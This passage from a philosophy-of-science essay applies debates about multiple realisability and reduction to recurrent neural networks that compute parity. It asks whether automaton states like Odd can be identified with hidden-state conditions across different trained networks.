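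Merely possible realisers are enough to refute an identity, because if two properties are identical, nothing could have one without the other. For example, nothing could have a mass of one kilogram without having a mass of 2.2 pounds. This is why defenders of the argument appealed to imaginary Martians and robots as well as to animals. Imaginary cases aren't needed for parity, since it is easy to write down two networks that compute parity with different weights. It is much less clear when two such networks realise the machine in different ways.

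### One bridge law for each network

Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identities hold within a domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives his example of a lottery. The lottery has only one winning number, yet it was 61 last week and is 03 this week. These claims are consistent because "only one" means one per week. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

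Jaegwon Kim developed this reply into an account of local reduction, in which each bridge law begins by naming a type of structure. For the hand-built network, the law would be:

*If a network has these weights and starts at (0, 0), it is in Odd if and only if o − a = 1.*

Kim conceded that multiple realisation rules out a general reduction of psychology, but thought that local reductions were normal in science and good enough for any reasonable purpose. The usual precedent is temperature, which philosophers still treat as a textbook case of reduction even though it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas and something else in a solid, a plasma or a vacuum.

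Critics object that local bridge laws are too narrow to support the broad generalisations science looks for. Ned Block asked what all the states called "pain" would then have in common, and Kim answered that they satisfy the same functional description. For Odd, that description is the role Lewis would use to define it. Ronald Endicott raised a more serious difficulty. If we keep narrowing the domain to avoid multiple realisation, we may be left with identities between individual occurrences instead of a reduction of the type.

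Endicott's difficulty can arise within a single network. Even has two realisers in the hand-built network, and a trained network may have thousands. John Bickle's reply to a similar worry about brains uses temperature again. The molecules of a gas can be arranged in indefinitely many ways at the same temperature, but all the arrangements have the same mean kinetic energy. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) likewise share the condition o = a. If a trained network's Even vectors share no condition except the outputs they lead to, the local bridge law is only a list, and Endicott is right that it reduces very little.

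One could also try to weaken the bridge laws. Robert Richardson argued in 1979 that Nagel's account needs only sufficient conditions, such as "if o − a = 1 in this network, it is in Odd". Such conditions are enough to derive what the hand-built network does from each of its hidden vectors, but not the general law that anything in Odd moves to Even on a 1. That derivation starts from an arbitrary system in Odd, so we also need to know which lower-level conditions the system might satisfy.

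Others think even two-way bridge laws are too weak unless they state identities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the Wiedemann–Franz law, which lets physicists infer a metal's thermal conductivity from its electrical conductivity, although nobody thinks the theory of either one reduces the theory of the other. Similarly, when two parity networks read the same string, each network's state can be inferred from the other's, but neither explains why the other works. A bridge map avoids this problem because it connects an automaton's states with hidden states of the same network.

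### Explaining with a disjunction

Anyone who wants one bridge law for all networks has to defend the disjunction. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes two reductionist claims. One is that physics can explain every particular event that the special sciences can explain, and the other is that it can explain every special-science law.

The claim about particular events seems to hold for networks, since the weights and the update rule explain why a given network outputs 1 after a given string. Sober thinks believers in multiple realisation are committed to a similar claim in general, because they assume that lower-level properties determine higher-level ones. In his view, this gives physics a kind of explanatory completeness that the other sciences lack.

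Putnam held that the more general explanation is better. Sober replies that science "aims for depth as well as breadth" and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. The two-state machine provides breadth by explaining in one line why every correct parity network changes its answer after a 1, while the weights provide depth by explaining how one network does this.

To explain the law itself, a disjunctive derivation would take each type of parity network in turn and show that its equations lead from Odd to Even on a 1. Butterfield, following Sober, holds that such a derivation can explain, and it would show why networks with nothing else in common all obey the law. But the law is also part of the definition of Odd, so a state that didn't lead to Even on a 1 would not be Odd, and no new network could break the law. A fairer question is therefore whether networks in Odd share anything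 beyond meeting the definition.

Colin Klein doubts that very different realisers of a kind have much in common. Materials scientists describe both steel and glass as brittle, but few of their discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass. The same is true of Odd. We learn nothing about a network that stores parity as a phase by swapping o − a in the hand-built network. Occasional wrong transitions do spoil a parity network's answers on long strings however it stores parity, but this follows from the transition table and the error rate, without any network theory.

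Kim concluded from similar considerations that a state whose realisers have different causal powers is not a proper scientific kind. Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences*, still defended the autonomy of the special sciences more than twenty years after his original paper. Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, offers a different defence. He argues that a functional category is a kind if it is a useful component in many successful models, even if it does not figure in many laws. His examples include short-term memory buffers and central pattern generators, which are circuits that produce a regular rhythm. Biologists use pattern generators to explain how lampreys swim and how lobsters digest, even though the circuits differ between animals.

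By Weiskopf's standard, the case for counting a flip-flop as a kind is strong, because many tasks require a system to hold a value until the next input. The case for Odd is weaker. A model might well include a parity counter as a component, but Odd is only one state of that counter.

### When are two realisers different?

Polger (2024) writes in *Multiple Realizability* that multiple realisation requires "relevantly different" realisers. Most of the recent debate is about which differences are relevant. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that many apparent cases arise because philosophers describe mental states and brain states at different grains. For example, they describe pain coarsely enough that humans and octopuses share it, but describe brains so finely that a human and an octopus in pain count as being in different brain states. Bechtel and Mundale expect mental and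 neural states to correspond when both are described at the same grain.

Parity networks partly support the view that multiple realisation disappears when function and realisation are described at the same grain. At a coarse grain, two of these networks may share both a function and a realisation, since each has two regions of hidden state space and an input of 1 moves the state from one region to the other. At a fine grain, their hidden vectors differ, but so do their functions. For example, one may output 0.97 where the other outputs 1.02, and they may fail on different long strings.

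Weiskopf agrees that the choice of grain should not be arbitrary, but thinks that a mismatch in grain can be justified. Someone who knows what a circuit does and wants to know how it does it must compare several possible mechanisms for that one function and rule some out. Researchers who study the inside of a trained network are usually in this position.

Lawrence Shapiro argues that an aluminium corkscrew and a steel one of the same design are not different realisations, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. This leads to a dilemma. If two realisers share the properties that enable them to do the job, they are not different realisations. If they don't, they are different kinds, and any laws they share will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

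Thomas Polger and Shapiro later set out conditions under which multiple realisation does occur. In the version that Weiskopf quotes, two systems must meet all four:

- The higher-level science classifies them together.
- The lower-level science classifies them apart.
- The features that separate them at the lower level are among those that unite them at the higher level.
- They differ more at the lower level than they do at the higher one.

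A clockwork watch and a digital one pass this test, but two clockwork watches fail it if one runs slow and the other fast only because their springs differ slightly in length. The test still leaves room for judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects were a genuine case of multiple realisation, but accepted in 2016 that they were.

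### Defences of multiple realisation

Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro's dilemma assumes the realised property and the realising property belong to the same thing. He argues that in scientific explanations, the properties of parts usually realise a property of the whole. This describes networks well, since Odd is a state of the whole network while each activation belongs to a single unit.

Ken Aizawa argues that changes in some parts can compensate exactly for changes in others. For example, rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit can change the unit's activation without changing any of the network's outputs. Aizawa would count this as multiple realisation of exactly the same property, which Shapiro had doubted was possible. Shapiro could reply that the unit contributes the same thing to the rest of the network in both cases, so the difference is no more relevant than the metal a corkscrew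 is made of.

Weiskopf's best biological example is lateral inhibition, in which active cells dampen their neighbours and so sharpen contrast. Horseshoe crabs achieve it with nearly random wiring and mammals with neatly layered retinas, and the two use different cell types and chemical messengers. He also cites a simulation of the three-neuron circuit that drives part of a lobster's digestion, in which varying the neurons' connections yielded more than 450,000 versions that produced the right rhythm. (Weiskopf gives the total number simulated as two million, but his percentages imply about twenty million.) These circuits are small recurrent networks, though many may differ only in ways that Polger and Shapiro would dismiss.

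Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can realise it. Brain cells communicate through diffusing chemicals as well as electrical pulses, and their metabolism is closely tied to how they process information. Cao thinks very few materials could do all of this at once, which makes Putnam's bet much less favourable than it looked. But she is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realisation for very specific capacities under restricted conditions. Parity is a very specific capacity, so it seems to fall under this exception.

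Trained networks fit Cao's argument well. Many different sets of weights can give the same rounded answers to strings of zeros and ones, but under Albertini and Sontag's conditions, requiring an exact response to every real-valued input sequence leaves almost no choice of weights. The number of realisations a machine has therefore depends on how much of the network's behaviour we include in the function.

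### Four pairs of networks

These philosophers were mostly writing about brains, but their criteria can also apply to pairs of networks that perform the same task. The table gives what seems the most natural verdict on whether each pair is a case of multiple realisation.

| Pair | Bechtel and Mundale | Polger and Shapiro | Aizawa and Gillett |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network and a copy with its units reordered | No | No | No |
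| Same fixed points and transitions, different geometry | No | No | Yes |
| Stable clusters and oscillation phases | Doubtful | Yes, on trials of the usual length | Yes |
| Automata with and without redundant states | No | Only if the extra states help to produce the answer | Yes |

**Reordered units.** Reordering leaves all the activations and their effects the same, so everyone should agree that there is one realisation.

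**Different geometry.** Suppose a tanh network and a ReLU network both remember three values using eight stable fixed points, but the points are in different positions in hidden space. Both networks remember because the hidden state stays near one of these points until an input moves it. The exact positions don't matter for memory, so the pair fails Polger and Shapiro's third condition. Aizawa and Gillett can point out that a different combination of weights and activation function produces the stability in each network. Weiskopf would ask whether there are independent grounds for putting the networks in different lower-level kinds. A difference in activation function might be enough, since it affects much more than memory, but a difference in random seed probably isn't.

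The hidden state circulates in Murray's network but stays put in a network that keeps the same total at three stable fixed points. This difference lies in how the networks keep their totals, so Polger and Shapiro's third condition holds. Their fourth condition holds as long as the networks give the same answers, but it becomes doubtful if the function includes trials of unfamiliar length, where Murray's formula predicts that his network would go wrong.

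Bechtel and Mundale could say that both networks have three distinguishable patterns of activity. McGrath and Russin (2024) answer this kind of argument in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*. If we describe brain areas so abstractly that artificial networks can have them too, we have defined the areas by their function, and areas defined that way have many realisations. "Three distinguishable patterns" is also a functional description, and circulating and stationary states realise it in different ways.

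The hand-built network carries forward three hidden vectors, and the version with a separate output unit carries forward two. Both compute the new parity from an "or" and an "and", and the extra vector only preserves these intermediate results for one more step. On Polger and Shapiro's account, the two networks should therefore count as computing parity in the same way. A network that counted ones modulo 4 would be a better candidate for a second way, because it would keep track of parity by cycling through its four states. On Bechtel and Mundale's account, if we describe the networks finely enough to separate their states, they realise different automata, so neither comparison shows one machine with two realisations.

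There is at least one plausible case of multiple realisation among networks on every view except perhaps Bechtel and Mundale's, but multiple realisation is much rarer than comparing the networks' weights would suggest.

### Why look inside the network?

People often infer from multiple realisation that the higher-level science can ignore the lower-level one. McGrath and Russin call this conclusion methodological autonomy and distinguish it from ontological autonomy, the claim that higher-level kinds are not identical to lower-level ones. They accept that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible premises, but deny that it supports methodological autonomy.

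Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, coconuts or a computer. A player who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pawns. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching would be greatly helped by seeing that the pieces in the front row look alike, which suggests they move alike. This clue is useful even though a game played with coconuts might not provide it.

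We don't know in advance what rules an unfamiliar trained network follows. Weiss and colleagues used hidden states to help find strings that their networks misclassified. They learned a fact about the automaton, which would be equally true of any other network with the same behaviour.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks might at best implement the symbolic systems that psychologists already studied, so psychologists could learn nothing from the networks. McGrath and Russin think this argument equivocates between two senses of "implement". In the strict sense, the whole computation is specified in advance and the network must match it. In the looser sense, the network may depart from the specification in informative ways. The digit network of Weiss and colleagues implemented the correct machine for its task only in the looser sense, and its departures from that machine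 were most of what made it interesting.

The same distinction undermines an argument against multiple realisation. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned that if mental states had many realisations, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and that because neuroscience is plainly relevant, mental states do not have many realisations. McGrath and Russin deny that multiple realisation would make neuroscience irrelevant. Similarly, success in explaining a network by examining its internals is not evidence that all networks trained on the same task work alike.

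### What can still be reduced

Putnam and Fodor's argument does not rule out reducing networks one at a time. The derivation for the hand-built network uses only that network's weights, so it would still be valid if every other parity network worked differently. The same is true for any trained network whose bridge map can be stated as a condition on activations.

We can reduce the type Odd for every possible network, but only in a thin sense. We can say that a hidden state is in Odd if, after any continuation, the network outputs 1 when the continuation contains an even number of ones and 0 when it contains an odd number. This definition uses only the update rule, the readout and the inputs, and it contains no disjunction of mechanisms. But it is the behavioural definition of Odd restated in network terms, so it can't explain how any network produces the behaviour. If both stable clusters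 and oscillation phases can realise Odd, a definition that described the mechanism would have to be disjunctive.

Between these extremes, a single reduction of an automaton can cover all the networks that share a mechanism. In most of the flip-flop networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared, one could identify a remembered combination of values with the region of hidden space from which the network settles at the corresponding fixed point. That bridge law would hold across several architectures and thousands of sets of weights. Kim expected local reductions to have domains narrower than a biological species, but for networks these domains need not follow architecture. Turner and colleagues found several different machines among networks of the same architecture, so the boundaries should be drawn where the dynamics change.
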